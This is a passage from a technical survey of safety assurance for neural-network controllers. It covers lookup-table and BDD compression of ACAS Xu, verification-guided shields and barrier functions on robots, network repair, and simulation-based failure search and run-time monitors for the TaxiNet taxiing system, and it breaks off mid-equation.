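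Compression matters more at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 now. At one byte per point, the grid would not fit in the 512 MB of their reference flight computer. They also expect a safety net for such a system to be considerably larger than theirs, and present their sizes as a demonstration of the method rather than an estimate for a certified product.

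### Exact compression without a network

Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams instead of a network, so there were no errors to correct. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input, in which branches that would continue identically share one copy of the continuation. For example, a full table for the rule "($x$ and $y$) or ($y$ and $z$)" has eight rows, but a diagram needs only three questions. The first is whether $y$ is true. If it is false, so is the rule. If $y$ is true, the next question is whether $x$ is true, and $z$ matters only if $x$ is false.

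The size of a diagram depends on the order of the questions and on how the inputs are encoded as bits. ACAS Xu tends to give the same advisory over large connected regions, so neighbouring grid points should have similar codes. In ordinary binary, going from 3 to 4 changes three bits, from 011 to 100. Boniol and colleagues instead used a Gray code, in which each step changes only one bit. They then used a program to reorder the questions, which reduced one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. They also left out the advisory with the largest diagram in each table, since it applies exactly when none of the others does.

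Each of the five tables (one for each previous advisory) has almost 90 million grid points and takes up 944 megabytes with its scores. Storing only the advisories, at one byte per point, would reduce each table to about 90 megabytes. The diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes each, or 11.9 in total, so they are 32 to 50 times smaller than the advisory-only tables. They cover all the speeds in the original grid. Boniol and colleagues checked the generated program against every table entry.

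Looking up a decision in the diagrams is also faster than running a network, averaging 3 to 7 microseconds on four small embedded computers, compared with 72 to 514 for a network. This advantage is minor because ACAS Xu makes only one decision per second.

A more serious limitation is that the diagrams store advisories without scores. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one before it picks an advisory, so the diagrams work for only one intruder at a time. Adding scores would make the diagrams much larger. The 2026 safety nets have the same limitation, because Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce only the best advisory. The networks that the 2021 team selected do estimate scores, so they might be usable with several intruders, unlike the diagrams or a plain table of advisories.

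For a single intruder, the diagrams are the better choice because they reproduce the table at every grid point in far less memory. ACAS Xu is therefore a good example of how to limit a network by proof, but it gives little reason to use a network for this task. A network is easier to justify when there is no finished table to compress, though such a task also lacks a ready-made fallback.

### Following the advisories over time

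Checking that a network agrees with the table covers only one advisory at a time. Two groups have examined whether the original networks, without a safety net, keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter.

Teuber and colleagues applied their method, which checks a network against a proved control envelope, to the VCAS networks. They assumed that the intruder flies level, and they left out "clear of conflict" advisories. The results depend on the previous advisory:

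| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | none | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | none | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
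| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In the two safe cases, no advisory other than "clear of conflict" leads to a near mid-air collision if the encounter starts in a state covered by the envelope's proof. These proofs don't cover intruders that climb or descend, and a partial search found counterexamples with such intruders in both cases. In one of the unsafe encounters, the previous advisory was to climb. The network then switched to a descent advisory, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

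Each of the 49,428 regions is a piece of the input space on which the network behaves linearly and which contains at least one counterexample. The regions differ in size, so their number doesn't show what share of the space is unsafe. Because the list is complete, engineers could use it for retraining or for placing a fallback, as in the cruise-control example.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backwards in time for collisions in the horizontal system. Their assumptions all favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that obeys each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

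1. Divide all possible collision states into small sets, 1,267,200 in the first attempt.
2. For each set, calculate where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on them. Keep only the states in which it would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from step 2. If no states are left, the collision can't happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
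5. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding.

The first collisions appeared within about a minute, and they also occurred without rounding. In one, the intruder approached from behind while the drone was already moving out of the way. The network turned the drone back into the intruder's path. Without any collision-avoidance system, the two aircraft would have missed each other.

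Random simulation rarely finds such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million. Bak and Tran drew the starting states evenly from the whole range, so these rates don't predict how often collisions would occur in real traffic.

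Their results also show that a proof at fixed speeds is little evidence of safety at other speeds. With the drone at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. An earlier proof for the simpler HCAS system at the same speeds had taken 227 hours of processor time. But over the full range of speeds they found many collisions. In their simulations at equal altitude, the colliding drones flew at 133 feet per second on average and the intruders at 998. Neither safety-net study covers such a combination, since both fix the two aircraft at equal or nearly equal speeds.

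Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for drones that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. These speeds could serve as a certified region in closed loop, with a fallback for all slower flight. They make up 18% of the drone's speed range, but few drones fly near the speed of sound, so the region's coverage by use would be close to zero.

Both studies tested networks, not the tables the networks copy. A safety net would remove any collision caused by a network's failure to copy its table, but not one caused by the table itself. Engineers could check whether any collisions remain in the 2026 design by running Bak and Tran's search on the complete system. The search only needs to run the controller at grid points, and this controller already rounds its inputs, so the result would apply to the system as built.

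### Errors in the table

Boniol and colleagues found direct evidence that the tables contain questionable entries. They used their diagrams to check the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had tried to prove about the networks, combining each property with a diagram and testing whether any grid point violates it. The tables violate four of the ten properties for at least one previous advisory. Two of these four originally concerned scores, which the diagrams don't store, so those two results must depend on how Boniol and colleagues restated the properties.

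Two of the other checks settle questions left open in 2017. One property requires the network, at certain angles and speeds, to advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex had found a counterexample in the network, but the table obeys the property, so the network had copied the table wrongly and a safety net would correct the mistake. A related property forbids strong turns whenever vertical separation is large. The tables for a previous "weak left" and "weak right" break it, so a safety net would preserve the strong turn, which may be merely unnecessary.

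Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, tested for danger more directly. They examined a development version of the vertical system for airliners, whose two tables have 38 million and 700,000 entries. They had already proved in which situations each advisory is safe, and they compared those situations with the ones in which the table gives that advisory. For "clear of conflict", they required that some other advisory would still be safe one second later. Parts of the table passed, but the team also found situations in which following it could lead to a near mid-air collision, and reported them to the developers.

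These counterexamples are only potentially unsafe. The comparison rejects any advisory that wouldn't stay safe if the pilot followed it forever, even if the system would strengthen or reverse it in time. It also leaves out corrections the full system makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground. And in some encounters, such as when two aircraft meet head-on at close range, no advisory can prevent a collision.

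For a fallback that copies a table, the consequences depend on whether the network makes the same mistake:

| Table's advisory | Network's advisory | What the hybrid system does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The same | Gives the safe advisory |
| Safe | Different and unsafe | Corrects the network |
| Unsafe | The same | Certifies the network and gives the unsafe advisory |
| Unsafe | Different and safe | Replaces the safe advisory with the unsafe one |

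In the last row, the safety net makes the system worse. This could happen only at points where the network differs from the table and is right, which may be rare. The third row is probably more common, because the networks match their tables at most points. An exhaustive check would pass in all four cases, because the property it checks is agreement with the table. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) bases a certification argument for the hybrid design on the same property.

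A table with counterexamples can still prevent many collisions. Developers usually judge these systems by how much they reduce near mid-air collisions in large simulations, and a system can do well on that measure while causing a few that wouldn't otherwise have happened. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is in service, and the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that it gained approval for European airspace in March 2025. The counterexamples from 2015 concern an earlier version, so they don't show that the current one has the same faults.

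Engineers who want the fallback to be safe, and not just faithful to the table, need a second property from another source, such as a control envelope. They could compare every table entry with the envelope, as Jeannin and colleagues did, and repair the entries that fail before copying any into a safety net. Where the envelope allows several advisories, the network could keep control if its advisory is one of them, even if the table has a different one, so the safety net would need fewer entries.

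## Controlled experiments: robots with selective shields

Without a lookup table, a robot's fallback has to compute each safe action as the robot runs, and a small onboard computer may not have time to do that at every step. Two related groups of researchers have therefore used verification to decide where a robot needs correcting, and tested the results in simulation and on two physical robots. Such experiments can reveal problems that a proof leaves out, like a shield that stops the robot from reaching its goal. But the runs are too few and too short to establish that accidents are rare.

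### From 60,000 unsafe boxes to a selective shield

Corsi and colleagues introduced verification-guided shielding in 2024 and tested it on two tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves around a flat arena. Its network has eight inputs: the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, the agent's position and the target's position. A rule forbids the agent from taking a step towards an obstacle if the step is longer than the distance to it. In Mapless Navigation, a wheeled robot steers using seven distance readings, plus the distance and direction to its target.

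The method has five steps.

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling method, splits the input space into boxes that look safe and boxes that don't.
2. Marabou, an exact verifier, checks every box that looks safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe set.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones.
4. A logic solver rewrites these boxes as a shorter formula.
5. At run time, a monitor checks whether the current input is in an unsafe box and turns the shield on only if it is.

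The exact checks took the longest, at 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors. The sampling took 4 to 8 minutes.

Clustering is necessary because the first two steps left about 60,000 unsafe boxes in Particle World. Checking one box takes up to 16 comparisons, two for each of the network's eight inputs, so a simple search through all the boxes could take 960,000. The network has only 448 weights, so the search could take far longer than the decision it guards. The clustering algorithm starts with every box separate and repeatedly joins boxes that are close together. If two boxes of width 1 have a gap of width 1 between them, the merged box has width 3, and a third of it may be safe, in which case the shield runs more often than it needs to.

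Looking up inputs in the formula from the fourth step was slightly slower than searching the boxes directly, so Corsi and colleagues left that step out of their timed runs.

### How much work the shield still does

The five best Particle World agents had completed 100 trials without a collision, but in a separate measurement without a shield, they collided at rates of 0.21 to 0.62%. If these rates are per trial, each agent had a 54 to 81% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so the collision-free trials were weak evidence of safety.

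With the shield on at every step, there were no collisions. But the agents needed 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without it, even though the shield changed only 5.3 to 11.0% of their actions. The selective shield reduced this cost considerably:

| Task (five agents each) | Steps with the selective shield active | Computing time, full shield | Computing time, selective shield | Time saved |
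|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 28.6–44.5% | 31–40× | 13–22× | 40.7–64.8% |
| Mapless Navigation | 1.3–61.7% | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 20.5–71.1% |

The multiples compare each shielded agent with the same agent without a shield. They depend on how many rules the shield checks, and Corsi and colleagues gave it 1,000 formulas per task. The percentage saved is therefore a better guide to other systems.

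The results suggest that the remaining time goes to searching the boxes and to activating the shield when it isn't needed. For three of the Mapless Navigation agents, the shield was active in less than 4% of steps, yet computing still took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. The shield can add only about 0.1 to that multiple, and most of the rest of the increase probably comes from the search. In Particle World, the selective shield was active much more often than the always-on shield had changed actions. If the selective shield changes actions at the same rate, it leaves the network's action unchanged in roughly two thirds to seven eighths of its activations. Better clustering could avoid some of these activations.

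The agents for each task differed only in their random starting weights, yet the shield was active in 1.3% of one agent's steps and 61.7% of another's. Engineers could therefore train many agents, measure how often each one needs the shield, and deploy the one that needs it least.

The safety evidence is less complete than the timing evidence. The collision-free result comes from the full shield. For the selective shield, Corsi and colleagues compared activity and time, and its safety in Particle World depends on the proofs. In Mapless Navigation, they skipped the exact checks to save time, so the guarantee is only statistical.

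### FEARL: a small network under a large one

A network with eight or nine inputs can't follow a spoken instruction or interpret a camera image, and verifiers can't handle models large enough to do so. FEARL, which Corsi, Kim and Fox presented in June 2026, therefore uses a large controller and a small safety module. The controller condenses the images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. The safety module, which has two hidden layers of 32 nodes, chooses the action based on the context and readings from simple sensors.

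ε-ProVe examines only the small module, and each rule has to hold for every possible context. In the certified region, the large model can therefore misread an image or invent an object, and the robot should still not choose a forbidden action. (The exception is the small unsafe share that a sampled certificate allows.) This works only for rules that simple sensors can check. A rule against putting a glass near the edge of a table would need the large model's understanding of the scene, and Corsi, Kim and Fox list such rules as future work.

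FEARL was tested in four simulated settings. One of the two indoor versions used SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Setting | Certified volume | Violations, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
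| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

With the selective shield, there were no violations in any setting. The drops of about two percentage points in success rate could be chance, since Corsi, Kim and Fox ran only 100 test episodes over different seeds. The drop from 80.1% to 68.2% with SmolVLA is less likely to be chance. If the success and violation rates are both per episode, SmolVLA lost more than four successful runs for every violation the shield prevented.

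An indoor episode can last 500 steps, so changing 1.13% of actions amounts to five or six changes in a full-length run. These few changes could do so much harm because the shield picks an action that obeys the rules, which may not be the best one for the task. A single forced turn can send the robot away from its goal, and the network may then steer it back to the same obstacle.

The outdoor figure includes a large volume where no rule applies, and the indoor figures are even harder to interpret. In the playground, the rules apply within 10% of any edge, which covers 36% of positions. Only 0.6% of the volume is uncertified, so the certificate covers at least 98% of the inputs to which a rule applies. The indoor rules, as written, apply only when two or three neighbouring distance readings are all below 0.2 metres, on a scale of up to 3 metres. Less than 1% of the input volume meets this condition,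 while 9 to 21% is uncertified, so the certificate could miss every input to which a rule applies. If a single short reading triggered a rule, the rules would apply to about half of the volume, and the certificate would cover at least 60% of that half.

### Eighteen runs on a physical robot

Corsi, Kim and Fox also ran FEARL on a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, in an indoor space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot relied on a language instruction, its tracked position and a laser scanner, with no overhead view. They did not retrain the network after moving it from simulation to the robot.

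The robot never collided in 18 runs with the shield, but it collided in 27.8% of runs (5 of 18) with the shield disabled. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time, so the shield probably helped.

How safe the shielded robot is remains much less certain. If its true collision rate is $p$, the chance of 18 runs without a collision is $(1-p)^{18}$. Setting this to 5% gives

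$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 15\%.$$

At 95% confidence, the experiment therefore rules out only collision rates above about 15%. Lowering this limit below 1% would take about 300 consecutive runs without a collision.

The success rate was 61.1% both with and without the shield, but 11 successes in 18 runs are compatible with true rates from about 36 to 83%. The shield could easily have lowered this robot's success rate as much as it lowered the SmolVLA version's in simulation.

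The certificate for the physical robot was also weaker than the ones in simulation. To keep the computation manageable, Corsi, Kim and Fox drew 100 points per box instead of 3,500. They report 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. By ε-ProVe's standard formula, 100 samples with no unsafe points give only 39% confidence in that 0.5% limit, even for a single box. For 97.6% confidence, the limit would have to be about 3.7%.

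In one reassuring failure during the runs, the tracking system gave the robot a wrong position. The robot lost its way to the goal but kept avoiding obstacles, because the shield used only the laser scanner.

### Barrier functions built from known failures

A shield normally has to choose between accepting an action and replacing it. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. The controller has to keep

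$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how cautious it is. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a keep-out line in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. At 1 metre from the line, the robot may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At 10 centimetres, the limit is 10 centimetres per second, and at the line itself the robot may not move any closer.

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, built control barrier functions from a network's known failures. During training, they recorded the situations in which the robot collided. They wrote a safety property by hand for the neighbourhood of each one, then used ε-ProVe to find the unsafe regions there. At run time, an optimiser makes the smallest change to the network's chosen speeds that satisfies the barrier condition for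 these regions and for any obstacle the sensors detect.

The simulated tests covered a wheeled robot and a water-monitoring boat, each with policies from three training methods. With the barrier, none of the policies collided in 100 test runs. On a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, the barrier cut collisions from 24.9% to zero over ten runs and raised success from 72.7% to 100%, but ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%.

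Success rose here, whereas in FEARL it fell. The barrier helped robots that would otherwise have got stuck, including in open space. A robot trained with heavy penalties for collisions can learn to stand still, and a correction that gets it moving again then improves its performance. The effect of a fallback therefore depends partly on what the network does wrong.

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues start from failures seen in training, so a failure that never occurred there gets no region of its own, and only the sensors can protect the robot from it. In verification-guided shielding, Corsi and colleagues turn the shield on everywhere except in the certified region, so it also covers overlooked failures.

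There is also a gap between their theory and their formula. With $p$ for the robot's position, the barrier function is

$$h = \lVert p - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2, \qquad d_{\text{safe}} = \max\left(\sigma, \lVert p - p_{\text{area}} \rVert^2\right),$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the obstacle, $p_{\text{area}}$ the centre of an unsafe region and $\sigma$ a fixed minimum. As printed, the required distance from the obstacle grows as the robot moves away from the unsafe region, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The derivative that they use also treats this distance as constant. The collision-free runs are therefore better read as an experimental result than as the consequence of a proof.

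All the robot experiments so far use ε-ProVe, and each team includes at least one ε-ProVe developer. A replication by an independent team would be valuable, especially one with more runs on physical robots.

### Repairing the network instead

A fence leaves the network's mistake in place, so the shield has to deal with it every time the robot returns to the fenced region. Engineers could instead change the network to remove the mistake, but a network uses the same weights for many inputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that changing even one weight can affect the output everywhere.

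Experiments on the ACAS Xu networks show how much the repair method matters. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), ordinary retraining on a set of sampled points raised the number of errors on those same points from 3 to 181. Calculating the smallest sufficient change to one layer fixed the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space, and the network still gave the right answer on all 5,466 test points it had got right before. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that repaired ACAS Xu networks agreed with the originals on 99.1 to 99.8% of a large grid, but this doesn't show whether the advisories that changed got better or worse.

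Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, measured the damage directly. They studied an underwater vehicle that has to stay within range of a pipe and Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. They divided each system's possible starting states into small regions and used a verifier to find the regions from which the network always completes its task. They then repaired each network by making random changes to its weights and keeping the useful ones. The protected version also rejected any change that caused a failure in a sample of states from the regions that already worked.

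| System and repair | Proved regions before | Proved regions after | Proved regions broken | Failing regions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 141 | 132 | 9 (6.4%) | 730 of 896 |
| Underwater vehicle, protected | 141 | 173 | 0 | 730 of 896 |
| Mountain Car, unprotected | 366 | 485 | 29 (7.9%) | 189 of 523 |
| Mountain Car, protected | 366 | 469 | 0 | 123 of 523 |

Protection did not reduce the share of failing regions fixed for the underwater vehicle, but in Mountain Car it lowered that share from 36.1% to 23.5%. Protection also covered only the proved regions and those already repaired. Mountain Car had 11 other regions in which the verifier had found no proof and sampling had found no failure. The totals imply that 10 of these began to fail after the protected repair.

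"Fixed" in this study means that all 100 sampled starting states succeeded. For the underwater vehicle, the protected repair removed 81.4% of the known failing regions, but the proved share of all 2,000 regions rose only from 7% to 9%. A scheme that gives the network control only where a proof exists would therefore benefit little. In Mountain Car, 410 of 900 regions still failed after the protected repair, so the car would need a fallback.

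Repair works better when engineers can change the network's behaviour in one place without changing the rest. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. Its tool, ReachECO, follows all possible movements of the system forward in time. If any of them reaches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action in the last cell before the failure. If no action there can help, for example because a car is already going too fast to stop, it goes back another step. It then changes only the cells it needs to and repeats the verification.

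In a cruise-control task, ReachECO changed 8.2% of the controller's behaviour, while retraining on the verifier's counterexamples changed 48 to 97%, depending on the type of network. A patch based on an earlier method changed only 1.2%. But the network it was applied to was safer to begin with, and the verifier couldn't handle the patched version, so nobody knows whether the repair was sufficient.

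In another task, a simulated car completed 1,000 test runs without an accident, yet the verifier couldn't prove it safe. ReachECO obtained a proof after 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the car almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues note that these cells may contain rare failures or may only look unsafe because the verifier's estimates are too cautious. Engineers face the same uncertainty when they restrict a system in a region that the verifier can't prove safe or unsafe.

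Kresse and colleagues describe their repaired controller as close to a "sparse, statically compiled shield". It overrides the original network in a fixed set of cells, as a lookup table would, without separately calculating a safe action at run time. Repair is therefore closer to fencing than it first appears. So far the method works only for systems with few dimensions.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, compared the running costs of the two approaches. In their experiments the unsafe regions were new obstacles that appeared after deployment, not failed proofs. Their repair builds a new safety proof for the area around each obstacle and changes the network there if necessary. In one task with three new obstacles, 200 runs gave these results:

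| | Repair | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing time | 95.7 s | 573.2 s |
| Successful runs | 100% | 97% |
| Average reward | 54.59 | 51.30 |
| Interventions | none | 1,354 |

The shield uses about 2.9 seconds of computing time per run, so repair takes less time overall after about 33 runs. In a second task, the threshold is about 146 runs. Lv and colleagues therefore recommend repair for lasting changes and shields for obstacles that soon disappear. Repair also lowered performance, by an average of 16.2% relative to the original network across four tasks with five new obstacles. The comparison used an ordinary shield, and a selective one might have narrowed the gap in computing time.

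Engineers can also combine a fallback controller with repair of the network. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) let a safety controller take over when necessary, then used data from its interventions to repair the network while changing its behaviour as little as possible. The safety controller protects the system from the start and is needed less over time. If the boundary is based on proof, the verifier would also have to run again after each repair.

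### Human fallback, long operation and wrong rules

In all these robot experiments, the fallback was a program. The activation rates suggest that a person couldn't simply take its place. The simulated indoor robot makes four decisions a second. If the physical robot worked at the same speed, a person would have to take over up to 19 times a minute with a shield that is active in 7.8% of steps. The activations may come in clusters, which would mean fewer but longer handovers. None of the studies measured how long each period in the uncertified region lasted, so their results don't show whether a person could have kept up.

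The runs were also short. An indoor FEARL episode lasts at most 500 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time. If the same limit applied to the physical robot, its 18 shielded runs lasted less than 40 minutes in total. That is too little time for sensors to drift, wheels to wear or the furniture layout to change.

Corsi, Kim and Fox counted real collisions on the physical robot, which tests the rules as well as the shield. But none of the teams deliberately gave a robot a wrong or incomplete rule to see whether anyone would notice. The published indoor rules contain at least two possible errors or gaps. As written, the rule against driving forward applies only if three neighbouring readings are all below 0.2 metres, so it would not apply if a chair leg blocked just the middle one. And if obstacles are that close on both sides, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward,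 which are the robot's only three actions, so the shield has none left to choose.

A correct rule can also fail because of the data it receives. The physical robot's software treats a missing laser reading as 3 metres of free space, but a reading can also be missing because a surface reflected the beam away. The software also averages each reading over three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. Suppose a person's foot appears 10 centimetres away where the scanner had measured 3 metres. With five scans, the average is still 68 centimetres after the fourth scan and drops below the 20-centimetre threshold only after the fifth, about half a second after the foot appeared. Until then, the shield would let the robot drive forward, even though the certificate would still be valid.

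## Simulation studies: camera systems that cannot be split into boxes

The robots' shields used a few distance readings. With a camera, which produces thousands of numbers at once, dividing up the input space fails for two reasons.

One reason camera systems cannot be split into boxes is that there would be too many boxes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. A controller given the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline would need only those two inputs. The camera version needs 128, even after engineers shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Halving each input's range just once would produce $2^{128}$ boxes, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

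The other reason is that nobody can write the property down. "The intruder is directly ahead" translates into a range of angles, but no formula picks out the pixel values that make up a valid picture of a runway. Almost every box would contain nothing but visual noise. Proofs about small pixel changes to a single picture don't cover a shadow or a change in the light. (FEARL avoids the problem by keeping images out of the module that the verifier examines.)

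### Searching a simulator for failures

A runway camera's image depends on a few facts about the world, such as the time of day, the clouds and the aircraft's position. Engineers can describe these facts with a handful of parameters and use a simulator to generate the image. They then search for parameter values that cause failures and define the boundary of safe operation in terms of those parameters.

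TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that other engineers later combined with a run-time monitor, is a well-documented example. Its network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane using VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses simulation settings, runs the simulations and scores the results. They varied six settings: the aircraft's sideways position, distance down the runway and heading, plus cloud type, rain and time of day.

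Boeing's rule was that the aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. VerifAI scores each run by how far it was from breaking the rule. If $e(t)$ is the distance from the centreline at time $t$, the score is

$$\rho = \min_t \left(1.5 - |e(t)|\right).$$

A run that strays 1.2 metres at worst scores 0.3, and one that strays 4 metres scores −2.5. A search algorithm can use these scores to move towards failures. In the main experiment, the aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

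TaxiNet met this rule in only 55.2% of over 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Plotting the scores against each parameter showed that the network did badly in the dim light of early morning and failed about 1,450 metres down the runway, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. Aircraft there typically ended up more than 30 metres off course.

The scores were better under cloud and fluctuated irregularly on clear afternoons, when Fremont and colleagues noticed the aircraft's shadow moving across the camera image. They turned off shadows in the simulator, which would be impossible on a real runway, and the fluctuations disappeared. When they re-ran the failures using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, the controller always met the rule, so the network was responsible for every failure.

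They next retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original set:

| Training images | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the problems with shadows and early light, but not the one at the intersection. The last network in the table did better there, though it still typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In a further experiment, the team added 20% more images to the random set. The success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the extra images were random, but fell to 73% when they all showed the intersection. As with the repairs in the previous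 section, changing a network to fix one region can make it worse elsewhere.

TaxiNet was a prototype, and its failure rates are no guide to those of vision systems in 2026, but the limits of the method haven't changed. Suppose a rare combination of conditions fills one part in 10,000 of the parameter space and always causes a crash. A search of 4,000 random runs would miss it 67% of the time. Trying ten values of each of six parameters would take a million runs, or almost a year of simulated time at 30 seconds each. Even then, each run would test only one point in its cell, while a verifier's proof covers the whole cell.

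A simulator also leaves out some conditions. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so they couldn't test the network in light rain.

### Learning when to hand over

A monitor needs more than a list of failures to decide what to do in conditions that nobody simulated. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a monitor for TaxiNet on 500 simulated runs.

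1. Choose inputs that the aircraft can observe reliably in operation. The weather and the time of day qualify. The camera image and the network's own output are poor choices, because the monitor is there to catch their errors.
2. Cut each run into short segments.
3. Label each segment by what happened shortly afterwards. Here a segment counted as safe if the aircraft kept to the rule (now 2.5 metres) in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps later. The delay gives the fallback time to act.
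4. Fit a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, that predicts the label from the inputs.

The first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised the alarm mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, so it captured the shadow problem even though nobody had specified it. But aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. None of the tree's inputs described skid marks, so more data with the same inputs would not have helped.

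Torfah and colleagues then added skid marks as an input and lengthened the segments to 10 time steps. After 10 steps on a marked stretch, the new monitor switched control to the fallback, a simple controller standing in for a human. The fallback steered the aircraft back to the centre, and the monitor returned control to TaxiNet once the marks ended.

Fremont and colleagues had included a tyre mark among their parameters but removed it because its effect was negligible. The two findings are compatible, since a single mark is different from a long stretch that hides the line. But anyone relying on the earlier result would have left out a parameter that mattered.

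Aviation engineers call the conditions under which a system is designed to work its operational design domain, or ODD. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses "novelty" for data that lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the description included one more parameter. A monitor that checks only the listed parameters can't detect such data.

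One advantage of decision trees is that people can read them. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) used trees to redraw the ODD of an automated parking system from simulation records. At run time, their system combines measurements of light, fog, rain and other conditions into a confidence score for the network that detects obstacles.

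Some of the printed rules look wrong. One excludes speeds above 44 kilometres per hour, while the next, under otherwise identical conditions, allows speeds above 57 if less than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls per hour. There is no obvious reason why driving faster would make a car safer, so the rule probably reflects which conditions the simulations happened to include. An engineer can spot this in a printed tree but would probably miss it in a neural network.

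### What a false alarm buys

A learned monitor can miss a failure, or it can raise a false alarm, handing over control when the network would not have failed. Torfah and colleagues penalized false alarms less than misses during training, and the resulting monitors raised more false alarms but missed fewer of the runs in which the aircraft left the runway. They illustrate this with example runs and give no error rates.

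To see the trade in numbers, let $q$ be the share of runs in which the network would fail on its own, $m$ the share of those failures that the monitor misses, and $f$ the share of good runs in which it raises a false alarm. If the fallback always succeeds, then

$$\text{failures} = qm, \qquad \text{availability} = (1-q)(1-f) + qm,$$

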